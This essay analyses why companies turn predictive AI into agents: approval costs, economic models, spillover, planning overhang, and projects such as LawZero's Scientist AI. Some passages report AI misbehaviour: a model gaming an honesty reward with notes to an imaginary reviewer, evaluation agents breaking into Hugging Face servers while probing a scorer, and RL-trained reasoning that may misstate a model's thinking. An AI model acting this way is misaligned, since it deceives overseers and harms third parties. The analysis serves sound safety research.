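A good general predictor provides much of what an agent needs. Building the rest still costs money, and an agent can do damage that a tool can't, so a company needs a reason to build one. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to Karnofsky's case for tools, the independent researcher Gwern argued that agents are worth more because no person has to approve each step, and that they can become more intelligent by choosing their own data, computation and experiments.

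### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a process. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a task takes, and the AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole task becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. However large s is, the speedup can never exceed 1/h. A trading firm whose staff cause half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed by improving its software.

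As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the time each task takes. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of working speed on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Suppose an employee spends 15 minutes per task approving steps while the AI waits. The last row is for a hypothetical, much faster model.

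| AI's working time | Total with approvals | Time saved by dropping approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 90 minutes | 17% |
| 40 minutes | 55 minutes | 27% |
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 75% |

A company could run many tasks at once, and OpenAI sells a setting of GPT-5.6 that coordinates several agents in parallel. But at 15 minutes per approval, one employee can approve only 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, no matter how many agents are running.

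Eventually the person using a tool may make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people and programs play as teams. At first the people chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program chose most of the moves, and by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, decided more and more games.

Making a tool more agentic can also improve it when people still make the decisions. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a person would watch next, then switched to a system that used RL to account for the later effects of its recommendations. According to Gwern, one of the system's developers called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Viewers still chose what to watch, but the system's goal now included their behaviour beyond the next video.

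### Are agents more intelligent?

Choosing what to learn from can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether it has melted at one temperature. Finding the melting point to within about a degree takes on the order of 1,000 tests if the temperatures are chosen at random, but only ten if each test uses the middle of the remaining range. For an acceptable error of ε, the number of tests grows with 1/ε when temperatures are random and with log(1/ε) when each test halves the range.

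Gwern finds similar advantages at every level of AI, from the parts of an input that a network processes to the experiments a system runs in the world. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match the tool when acting is useless and beat it when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to tell these situations apart. It also compares the best possible systems without holding data and computation equal, and Gwern accepts that a more flexible system can need more data and much more computation to train. Researchers who consider training on fixed data the best use of computing power would expect that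 difference to matter.

A larger problem is that many of Gwern's examples don't need an agent in the ordinary sense. Every transformer, including a pure predictor, has attention, which selects the parts of a text to use. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on the model's own attempts, but the finished model only answered questions. In the melting example, a predictor could suggest the next temperature and a person could run the test. These examples show that making choices helps a system learn, but developers can often get that benefit without letting the system act on the world afterwards.

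The remaining advantage is that an agent can gather information during the task. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of results from Anthropic's model card, reports a test of this on 2,500 difficult exam questions. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% by reasoning alone, and 64.7% with web search, code execution and up to 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and had another model look for transcripts in which Mythos had found the answers online.

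Tools therefore removed nearly a fifth of the errors, which supports Gwern's argument, but the model without tools still scored seven eighths as high as the model with them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of choosing, because the version with tools had more information. A chatbot that searches the web before answering still leaves the important decisions to people. The advantage of acting is probably larger in work like fixing software, where running the program reveals things that reading the code would not.

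### Asking a tool for the best plan

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a different reason why tools might become agents. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could involve copying the tool's software into another system, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

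Commenters objected that this requires a tool that can model itself and the ways people might modify it. Google Maps, for example, searches only over routes, so it will never recommend being given control of the car. Another commenter thought that instructing a tool to do one finite thing and then stop would keep it passive. Someone replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop even when the plan is to make it an agent. A further reply, apparently from Armstrong, was that the argument holds in a toy example but it remained unclear how far it generalises.

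Armstrong's argument is stronger for general-purpose predictors than for route planners. A predictor that can estimate whether any plan will work can also evaluate the plan "run this predictor in a loop". If that plan is the best one, an accurate predictor will rank it first, even if it has no goal of becoming an agent. But the owner still has to accept the recommendation, and companies already know that they can build agents, so the recommendation adds little to today's commercial pressure. It would matter more if a tool proposed a complicated plan and its users didn't realise that carrying it out would create an agent.

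### Tool World and Agent World

To estimate how much money is at stake, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme assumptions. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's jobs, carry out research by themselves and eventually multiply. Output Y in the two worlds is

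Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, with ω somewhere between 1 and 10. The exponent α is 0.35. If there were as many agents as workers and each did one person's work, output would immediately be 2^0.65, or about 1.57, times as high. In Tool World, AI can raise output only by speeding up the growth of A, and people have to do the research.

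Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of that figure. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. Tool World had the larger economy in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

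Sytsma calls the faster growth in Agent World unsurprising because it follows from the model's assumptions, under which the number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that agents are safe and can perfectly replace people, and that the economy adjusts without disruption. Studies of current AI suggest that it complements human workers, which is closer to Tool World. Sytsma warns that the scenarios are stylised and are not predictions.

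The model is more useful as a rough guide to what people would give up by refusing to build agents. To make up for its slower growth to 2045, Tool World would need other advantages, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025's annual output. Sytsma points out that this requirement is fairly easy to meet if agents could cause a catastrophe. But a company deciding whether to sell an agent compares its own revenue and costs, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

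Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, also expect economic pressure towards autonomy. They accept that a system could in theory be extremely intelligent without being an agent. But human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in use, so developers have a continuing reason to use less of it. They conclude that the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous. This is a judgement about incentives, not a measurement. They also describe how accidents, public opposition and stricter liability could make further development commercially unattractive.

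### What autonomy costs

A company that stops approving an agent's actions saves wages but takes on more risk. Suppose each approval takes an employee 15 minutes, which costs $15, and dropping it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error. The company should drop the approval if the error would cost $5,000, because the expected loss is $5, but keep it if the error would cost $1 million, because the expected loss is then $1,000. This helps explain why agents caught on early in programming, where tests catch many mistakes and programmers can undo most changes.

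Liability law affects how much of that loss the company has to pay. When a person approves an action, that person is an obvious candidate for responsibility. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of liability for AI agents, notes that leading systems already take complex actions that no human conceived or authorised. A company would keep more human approvals if it had to pay for all the resulting harm than if victims had to bear the loss themselves.

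The risk may also increase with the length of the task. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) proposes that pressure builds up as an agent works in a changing environment, until the agent starts to reinterpret or ignore safety rules to keep making progress. Two agents that use the same model could behave differently because of what has happened to them. A short test might therefore miss the problem.

Companies can choose how much freedom to give an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels, defined by the user's role, and shows that a developer can change the level without changing the model or its tools. Strict liability could keep agents at the lower levels for a while, but a company could quickly raise the level if the law or its customers' preferences changed, because it wouldn't need a new model.

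### How people use agents now

Developers are aiming for autonomy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift towards systems that take a general instruction, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and form and carry out a plan. OpenAI divides AI development into five stages. Stage three is agents that can work for several days, and stage five is systems that can function as whole organisations. Even Bengio, who set out to build a predictor without goals, now plans an agentic version.

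Customers are buying agents too, at least for programming. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity from coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and that users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, use it an average of 20 hours a week.

Many of these users have little interest in approving every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic checks, and in August 2026 the company began making it the default for most individual and team plans. Business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests. In testing, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught 89%.

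These figures come from a company that sells the agent, and the customers who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway. People may also have approved 97% of requests because nearly all of them were harmless. Still, if people rarely catch the dangerous ones, approvals take time and provide little protection.

Users still supervise agents, but the way they do it has changed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. The longest sessions without interruption lasted more than 40 minutes. These agents have less than the full autonomy in Sytsma's Agent World, but this kind of supervision avoids most of the delay that Gwern describes.

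### Better predictors make agent work more profitable

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with printers and ink. Gwern observes that an agent benefits from being a better tool because it understands its surroundings better. If this makes prediction and agent-specific work complements, a better predictor should also lead companies to spend more on that work, such as building training environments and memory systems.

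Suppose an agent's model works out how to do a task with probability p, and the agent then carries it out without getting stuck with probability q. The agent needs both steps to complete the task, so it succeeds with probability p × q. A company has a million tasks worth $1 each, and it can spend $200,000 on agent-specific work that would raise q from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Predictor | Success before the work | Success after the work | Value of the work |
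|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4 | 20% | 32% | $120,000 |
| p = 0.8 | 40% | 64% | $240,000 |

The work is profitable only with the better predictor, so the company doesn't do it with the weaker one. The better predictor therefore improves the agent directly, from 20% to 40%, and also makes it worth paying for the work that raises it to 64%.

This may help explain why developers with better pretrained models tend to do more agent training. If a developer pays for extra training because its pretrained model improved, the gains from that training are also spillover.

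Gandhi's experiments with number puzzles are a small-scale example of this complementarity. The same RL improved Qwen far more than Llama, so a developer would gain much more per dollar by training Qwen.

Agent-specific work can also be very valuable when the model stays the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds that ran Astra as an agent on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The first kept only the notes Astra chose to save, while the second also kept its earlier reasoning. With the second scaffold, at the same "high" reasoning setting, the score rose from 54.8% to 99.9% and the cost fell from about $41,000 to $19,000.

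But agent-specific work doesn't always add more as the model does better. The second scaffold added 80 points at the "low" setting and only 36 at the maximum setting, partly because no score can exceed 100%. A very good predictor might similarly leave less for agent-specific work to improve, although reasoning for longer is not the same as having a better predictor.

A good tool can also compete with agents for customers. Eric Drexler, who studies the long-term effects of technology, argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency. Someone who needs a protein's structure may need only a prediction. But when customers want the whole job done for them, better predictions make an agent more attractive.

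Even a predictor designed for safety can raise the demand for agents. In the approval example, the company kept its employee because removing them would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million error. If a guardrail reduced that added chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would fall from $1,000 to $10. Approval costs $15, so the company would save money by letting the agent work alone.

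## How spillover changes the lead of non-agentic systems

Better base models, cheaper chips and shared techniques can all make agents arrive sooner. If agents arrive soon enough, predictors lose the head start they should get from being advanced first. A simple model shows how this head start depends on spillover, but its numbers are invented because nobody has measured its inputs.

### The spillover ratio

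Suppose a predictor would normally reach some level of ability L months before an agent does, and a project brings the predictor forward by a months. The spillover ratio, s, is the number of months by which agents come forward for each month by which the predictor does. Agents then arrive s × a months sooner, and the lead becomes

L + (1 − s)a.

If the lead was 24 months and the project brings the predictor forward by 12, the results are as follows.

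| Spillover ratio | Agents arrive sooner by | New lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 months | 33 months |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 27 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 14.4 months | 21.6 months |

A longer lead helps people prepare for agents only if it is worth more than the preparation time lost. With a ratio of 0.75, people lose 12 months before the predictor arrives and gain only 3 months with the predictor but without agents. They are better prepared only if a month with the predictor is worth more than four months without it. In general, a month with the predictor has to be worth more than 1/(1 − s) months without it, where s is the ratio. This threshold is 1.33 months at a ratio of 0.25 and grows without limit as the ratio approaches 1. The calculation leaves out other benefits of having the predictor early, such as new medicines.

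The ratio probably varies widely between projects. It is likely close to zero for a protein model. For a general language model it could be near 1, and it could exceed 1 if small gains in accuracy let agents finish much longer tasks. The correlation between general ability and agent performance isn't enough to determine the ratio, because the two share causes.

### Conversion time

A constant ratio is too simple, because nobody can convert a predictor into an agent until the predictor exists. Let t be the month when the predictor arrives, and let c be the conversion time, the number of months it takes to build an agent from it. Let r be the month when agents would arrive by their own route, without this predictor. Agents arrive by whichever route is faster:

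agent date = min(r, t + c), so lead = min(r − t, c).

Suppose r is month 72, and a project brings the predictor forward from month 48 to month 36.

| Conversion time | Predictor arrives | Agents arrive | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 48 | Month 54 | 6 months |
| 6 months | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| 30 months | Month 48 | Month 72 | 24 months |
| 30 months | Month 36 | Month 66 | 30 months |

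If conversion takes 6 months, the project makes agents arrive a year sooner and does not lengthen the lead. If conversion takes 30 months, agents arrive 6 months sooner and the lead grows by 6 months.

That makes the average spillover ratio 0.5 for the 30-month conversion time, but the ratio depends on how much earlier the predictor arrives. Moving the predictor from month 48 to month 42 doesn't bring agents forward, because developing them directly is still at least as fast as converting the predictor. Each month the predictor moves beyond that brings agents forward by a month. A small project could therefore have no spillover even if a larger one of the same kind has a lot.

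Shared chips and techniques can speed up the agents' own route as well. If the project also moved r from month 72 to month 63, agents would arrive in month 63 instead of month 66, and the lead would be 27 months.

The predictor's lead can't exceed the conversion time, however early the predictor arrives. Slowing conversion may therefore be a better way to lengthen the lead than speeding up predictors. If the predictor still arrives in month 48 but conversion takes 12 months instead of 6, the lead doubles and agents arrive 6 months later, which also gives people more time to prepare.

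The time it takes to turn a non-agentic model into an agent depends on how good the agent has to be and whether anyone knows how to build it. Programmers soon used Auto-GPT to run GPT-4 in a loop, but this produced a poor agent. Once DeepSeek had a working training method and a good base model, it trained R1-Zero in about eight days, although R1-Zero could only write text. Finding the method took much longer, but other developers can now skip that step.

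Software may shorten the process further. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) describes a method that improves only the scaffold and leaves the model and its tools unchanged. It starts from a minimal program with no complete strategy, and an optimiser revises the code using the agent's experience on training tasks. Results on a separate set of tasks determine which revisions to keep. If methods like this work well, engineers will spend less time on conversion.

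### The planning overhang

A long lead also has a drawback, because letting an agent consult the best predictor at the end of it might improve the agent very suddenly. By the time an agent reaches a given level of ability, predictors have had the whole lead to improve beyond it. If the length of plan that predictors can handle doubled every six months, they could handle plans 16 times as long as agents could after a 24-month lead, and 45 times as long after 33 months.

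Larks (2024) argued in *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* that an agent that can get plans and forecasts from a language model may be effective as soon as it has a goal. People who worried about AI had often imagined instead that the first goal-seeking agents would be bad at planning and have little influence. Larks called the planning ability already available in language models a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang.

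One response would be to ban agents and promote tools. Larks doubted this would work, because machine-learning researchers enjoy building things and would build agents anyway. Larks also raised the possibility of speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents become influential before much planning ability has accumulated. This is the reverse of advancing non-agentic AI first.

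Larks also thought some safety research could make matters worse. Suppose human planning scores 100, and research on hallucinations raises a language model's planning from 95 to 105. A person then gains 5 points from the better model, while an agent that relies on it for planning gains 10. The example assumes people get nothing from a planner slightly worse than themselves, which is doubtful when the planner is much faster and cheaper. Larks made an exception for safety research that applies directly to future agents, such as work that helps people understand them.

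Speeding up agents is a risky remedy. One commenter objected that people who clear the way to dangerous AI can't expect everyone else to stop where they do. *The Agency Overhang*, an essay about the gap between what language models can work out quickly and the complex plans they can carry out, also treats the gap as a danger. But it explicitly rejects rushing to build agents, because it argues that the danger comes from the powerful cognitive abilities that already exist, not from the lack of agents. If better scaffolds alone could produce large gains, anyone with paid access to a language model might be able to build a dangerous system.

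So far, agents have not improved suddenly by drawing on a large amount of planning ability that had gone unused. AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk gives approximate METR time horizons of 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for o1-preview, OpenAI's first long-reasoning model. METR later put GPT-5 at about three and a half hours. This growth is fast, but the speaker, Joel Becker of METR, called the trend surprisingly steady, and it held through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the latest model he showed.

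Larks wrote in 2024 that the leading systems did not seem particularly agentic. Companies have since turned their best language models into agents, so unused planning ability has had little time to build up. This weakens the case for speeding up agents now. But a long ban on agents could still be unsafe, because if predictors improved for several years during the ban, it would create the overhang that Larks described.

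### Can faster agents now mean slower progress later?

According to a 2023 argument, improving language-model agents was roughly neutral, or perhaps good, because it would reduce an overhang of easy improvements not yet made. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models and comparatively little on agents. As agents became more valuable, investment would rise and researchers would quickly make the easy improvements. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later, when AI would be more dangerous.

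The argument came with a rough estimate. Speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later. A later day might be worth twice as much, because researchers could study more dangerous systems directly and governments would take the problem more seriously. If g is the share of a day that comes back and w is the value of a later day relative to a present one, the net effect is

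g × w − 1.

With g = 0.5 and w = 2, the result is zero. The argument allowed g to range from 0 to 0.9, which gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Even on this view, deliberately speeding up agents was a poor way to improve safety, because companies were already looking for the same improvements and success would attract more investment in AI generally.

The same reasoning applies to spillover from predictors. If a predictor project reveals a cheap way to improve agents that others would have found a year later, part of the acceleration is temporary. Computing hardware is the opposite case in the 2023 argument, because progress now is expected to lead to faster progress later. A project that causes chip companies to expand could therefore have more spillover in the long run than it first appears to.

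Agents now use a large share of the world's computing power, and the leading companies train their models to act, so the premise that agents receive little investment no longer holds. The large gains from reinforcement learning showed that the models of 2023 and 2024 had unused ability, but companies have already exploited much of it. Improving agents further today probably gives back a smaller share of the time than the estimate assumed, although nobody has measured that share.

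### Agents with readable plans

Spillover would be less worrying if the agents it sped up were unusually safe. The 2023 argument also included the claim that agents built from language models and scaffolds are safe in this way. Such an agent divides its work into steps that people understand and passes readable text between them. If the scaffold does more of the work, the agent can be equally capable with a less powerful language model. A weaker model is less likely to deceive its developers, and people can inspect more of what the agent does.

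*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 paper by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, gives a detailed version of the claim. The language agents it describes store goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file, and call a language model to reason about them. In one simulated town, such an agent had the goal of running for local office and spent the day asking its neighbours to vote for it.

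Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with agents that learn goals through RL. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to turn the red brick upside down. A developer can tell a language agent to stack the bricks, and the language model's common sense keeps the agent from flipping the brick instead. Another RL agent, trained to open chests where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys when it had more than enough. A language agent can work out that spare keys are useless. People can also read a language agent's plan and stop the agent if the plan is harmful.

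They then estimated how much this could reduce the risk of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AGI. They started with four probabilities from Joseph Carlsmith, each conditional on the ones before it, and tried a large and a modest reduction.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
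| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the final figures only as illustrations, and the figures depend on how one turns phrases such as "very substantial" into numbers. The estimates also include a judgement that developers will adopt language agents widely. They cover only loss of control. Kirk-Giannini pointed this out in reply to a critic who argued that an AI that follows instructions is also more useful to people who want to cause harm.

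Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, described three possible sources of an agent's goal-directedness: a language model may imitate an agent in its training text, developers may train it to achieve results, or a scaffold may give it an explicit goal. Cotton-Barratt greatly preferred scaffolds, because people can read the agent's thoughts and rewrite its goals. Cotton-Barratt worried about training for results because developers might not understand the goals it produced, and the model might then have a reason to misstate its thoughts.

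Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested training models to give truthful and helpful answers but not to achieve broad effects in the world. An intensive automated search for the scaffold that works best on one set of tasks could also be dangerous, since the scaffold might pursue a goal nobody had written down. The method in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* is an automated search of this general kind, although it produces code that people can read.

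These arguments support only some kinds of spillover. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that it may be safer to build no agents, but they worry that larger language models could unexpectedly develop goals even without the means to act. They would rather give an agent a better memory and more tools than give it a much more powerful language model. A predictor project instead improves the language model and leaves the scaffold to others.

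### What reinforcement learning changed

In the comments on the 2023 argument, one critic predicted that agents' plans wouldn't stay readable. The critic expected developers to get better results by using RL to train the whole agent on complicated tasks, which would lead the model to do more of its planning internally. The reply was that language models owed much of their success to copying human steps of reasoning, and that training on final results would add little.

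Both sides were partly right. Written reasoning and tools have become more important, as predicted in the reply, but training on results has also added a great deal, as it did for R1-Zero. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies RL to software agents much as the critic expected. The agent makes 64 attempts at each of 16 problems per training step, and its reward depends on the result of running the code. The training covers the whole sequence of searching, editing and testing.

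The same project also found that using RL to train a model to repair code, without letting it act as an agent, improved its later performance as an agent. A developer who wanted only a better code-repair tool could therefore speed up progress on agents unintentionally.

Elaborate scaffolds now seem to matter less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the companies' specialised coding products with METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop like ReAct. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the specialised products did no better. This suggests that most of the agents' ability came from the models, though it doesn't show that any loop would work as well, because METR had put considerable effort into its own scaffolds.

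*ReCreate* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It compared five scaffolds running GPT-4o on 300 software bugs. Between them, the scaffolds solved 184 bugs, but the best one solved only 147, and just 52 were solved by all five. Some of the difference is probably luck, because five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more bugs than one. GPT-4o also predates most of the training that made later models good agents. But the scaffold made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on interactive puzzles in 2026, so developers still benefit from better ones.

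Training can also move some of a scaffold's instructions into the model's parameters, where people can't read them. *SkillScaffold* (2026) gave a model written advice during RL, mostly on tasks where it had failed without help. The researchers later tested the model without the advice, on training tasks where the advice had helped early on. Its success rate had risen by 29.6 percentage points on the ALFWorld household tasks and by 65 points on a set of simulated science tasks. Some of this gain probably came from ordinary practice. *PATS* (2026) compared training a small model with and without such advice. With the advice removed, the model trained with it assigned a higher probability to a set of successful attempts than the model trained without it.

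The replacement for a scaffold can still be readable, though. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model trained to write out longer reasoning on an arithmetic task eventually did better than one that wrote shorter reasoning and used a search program to check its steps. The longer reasoning, which people could still read, took over the scaffold's work.

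RL makes it less certain that a model's step-by-step reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *o1 is a bad idea* argues that a reader could largely trust GPT-4's reasoning, but that OpenAI's o1 moved away from this because RL rewards whatever text leads to a good result. The essay also predicts that RL will make it more important to specify goals exactly. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* describes the unfulfilled hope that laboratories would keep to language modelling and use RL only to make models helpful, without greatly increasing their ability.

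An incident in July 2026 also weakens the premise that agents given instructions in plain language will do what people meant. Agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an investigation, METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles the case of the robot that turned over the Lego brick, although the incident alone doesn't show that RL was the cause.

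Readable reasoning still has some value for safety. METR relied partly on the model's reasoning traces when it assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and those traces would have been of little use if they were unrelated to the model's behaviour. Agents built on language models may therefore remain easier to supervise than agents trained by RL from scratch. But the large safety advantage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described applied to agents whose goals came from a file, and developers now also train the underlying model to pursue results. This training starts from the same base models, so a better predictor speeds up the development of these agents too, and its spillover no longer goes mainly to the safer kind.

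## Attempts to advance non-agentic AI without advancing agents

A developer that wants to advance predictors without advancing agents has to withhold something that agents need. It can train its model for a different purpose, restrict the model to one subject or keep the parameters secret. Developers as a group can also do less of the training that teaches models to act. Each approach blocks only some of the ways that progress in predictors can speed up agents.

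### LawZero and a different training objective

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI, which it plans to train to judge whether claims are true. According to LawZero (2026), separate code that people can audit will handle web searches and other tool use, and a guardrail will withhold answers that look too risky. A company that used the trained model to build agents would have to add the tool-use training that GPT and Claude models already have.

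LawZero's work could still speed up agents in most other ways. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio argues that LawZero can keep almost all the techniques and data behind models like Claude and ChatGPT. The main differences are the training objective and the format of the data. This makes the project much cheaper to start, but anything LawZero learns about the shared techniques and data is equally useful to companies that build agents.

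By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and it hoped to get hundreds of millions with government support. Training a model from scratch at the scale of the leading companies would cost billions. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic spent $35 million on research computing every three days in 2025. LawZero is therefore too small to affect the supply of chips. Its ideas could still affect agents, since useful techniques such as Muon can be developed on a small budget.

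Reusing other developers' work also makes it hard for LawZero to finish Scientist AI before companies build comparable agents. Suppose a company finishes a base model in January and turns it into an agent by March. LawZero gets an equally good base model at the same time, but needs until June to turn it into Scientist AI, three months after the agent. Better base models would bring both dates forward without changing the gap. To finish first, LawZero would have to convert base models faster than the companies do, or pay for its own pretraining. The delay matters because a guardrail has to keep up with the agent it guards. Wiblin mentions critics who think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

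Bengio has since become more worried about time. He told CBS News that LawZero had shifted towards goals it could reach sooner (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). LawZero now wants to demonstrate a way of training AI that does not almost systematically lead to reward hacking.

Agent developers would value such a method highly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the trouble reward hacking caused. In February the company discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model, which had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacks and broken tasks.

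If LawZero's method prevented reward hacking, agent developers would spend less time dealing with it and could run RL for longer before the model learned to cheat. LawZero would probably welcome this, because the resulting agents should be safer. But agents would also arrive sooner. LawZero could not prevent this by keeping its capability research secret, because the speedup would come from its safety research.

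How far the method spreads may depend on how well it works. Bengio thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would then have reason to be investing in it already. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to their existing methods. If Bengio is right, companies will eventually want the method for their own products, many of which are agents. Otherwise, less of the progress will carry over to agents, but the predictor will struggle to keep up with them.

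Researchers could test how much the new objective limits spillover by training an ordinary base model and a Scientist AI predictor with the same data and computing power, then giving both the same agent training. If the predictor became a worse agent than the base model, the objective would have reduced how much pretraining helps agents. LawZero has proposed experiments on its safety assumptions, and this one would test the proposal's effect on agents.

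### Narrow systems

A developer can avoid more of the ways its work might speed up agents by building a narrow system instead of a general one. Nobody could use AlphaFold as the starting point for a coding agent, and its training data wouldn't help either. But a narrow project still uses chips that other developers can rent later, and it may produce a general technique, as translation research did with the transformer.

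However, a narrow system can still be very useful to agents. For example, an agent could practise inside a model that only predicts what a computer will display after a given command, much as agents practise in DreamGym. It could also use the model to compare commands before running them. Someone choosing which narrow systems to fund should therefore ask how much each system's subject overlaps with what agents do.

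Narrow systems also can't do everything that Bengio wants from Scientist AI. A protein model can help people develop medicines without an agent, but it can't serve as a guardrail for a general-purpose agent, which might send an email in one step and move money in the next. To judge the harm from either action, a guardrail needs much of the general knowledge that makes a predictor useful to agents.

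### Keeping the weights secret

A developer can also let people query a predictor without giving them its weights. Outsiders then can't train it further with RL or remove a guardrail that runs on the developer's computers. But they can still call the model in a loop, as Auto-GPT's users did with GPT-4.

The developer could slow such loops by limiting the number of questions each user can ask per day. Suppose an agent compares 20 possible actions at each of 50 steps, so it asks 1,000 questions per task. With a limit of 200 questions a day, the task takes five days. A journalist checking a few claims might never reach the limit, but a chemist screening 10,000 molecules would need 50 days. A guardrail would need a much higher limit because it has to check every action of every agent it protects. The developer could make exceptions for approved users, but would then have to trust them not to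 run such loops.

Limits on how many questions each user can ask also do little to prevent distillation. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's ability to smaller models with about 800,000 examples. At 200 questions a day per account, someone with 1,000 accounts could collect that many in four days. A predictor that outputs only a probability would be much harder to copy this way, because a single number contains far less information than a worked solution. It would also be less useful to people who want to know why a claim is probably true.

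Competitors can learn from a product even when they can't copy it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview but withheld its weights and full reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek published R1 with a detailed account of its method. OpenAI's secrecy evidently did not keep competitors from using the technique for long. DeepSeek may have started similar work earlier, so we can't tell how much it learned from OpenAI's success.

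Secrecy also requires good security. Bengio warned CBS News that models can leak and that people can copy the methods behind them. He was talking about the leading AI companies, but a capable version of Scientist AI would face the same risk. Anyone who obtained its weights could bypass a limit on questions.

### Limits on training for action

Limits on RL environments, tool-use training and records of agents at work would slow the conversion of base models into agents. Developers could still improve base models and the chips they run on, so non-agentic predictors would keep their lead over agents for longer.

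Most rules have focused on pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that efforts to regulate advanced AI in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable systems. By then, companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. A limit on pretraining would hold back predictors as well as agents, and developers could still use RL to get more out of existing base models. Such a limit may be a sensible way to slow AI overall, but it would not favour predictors.

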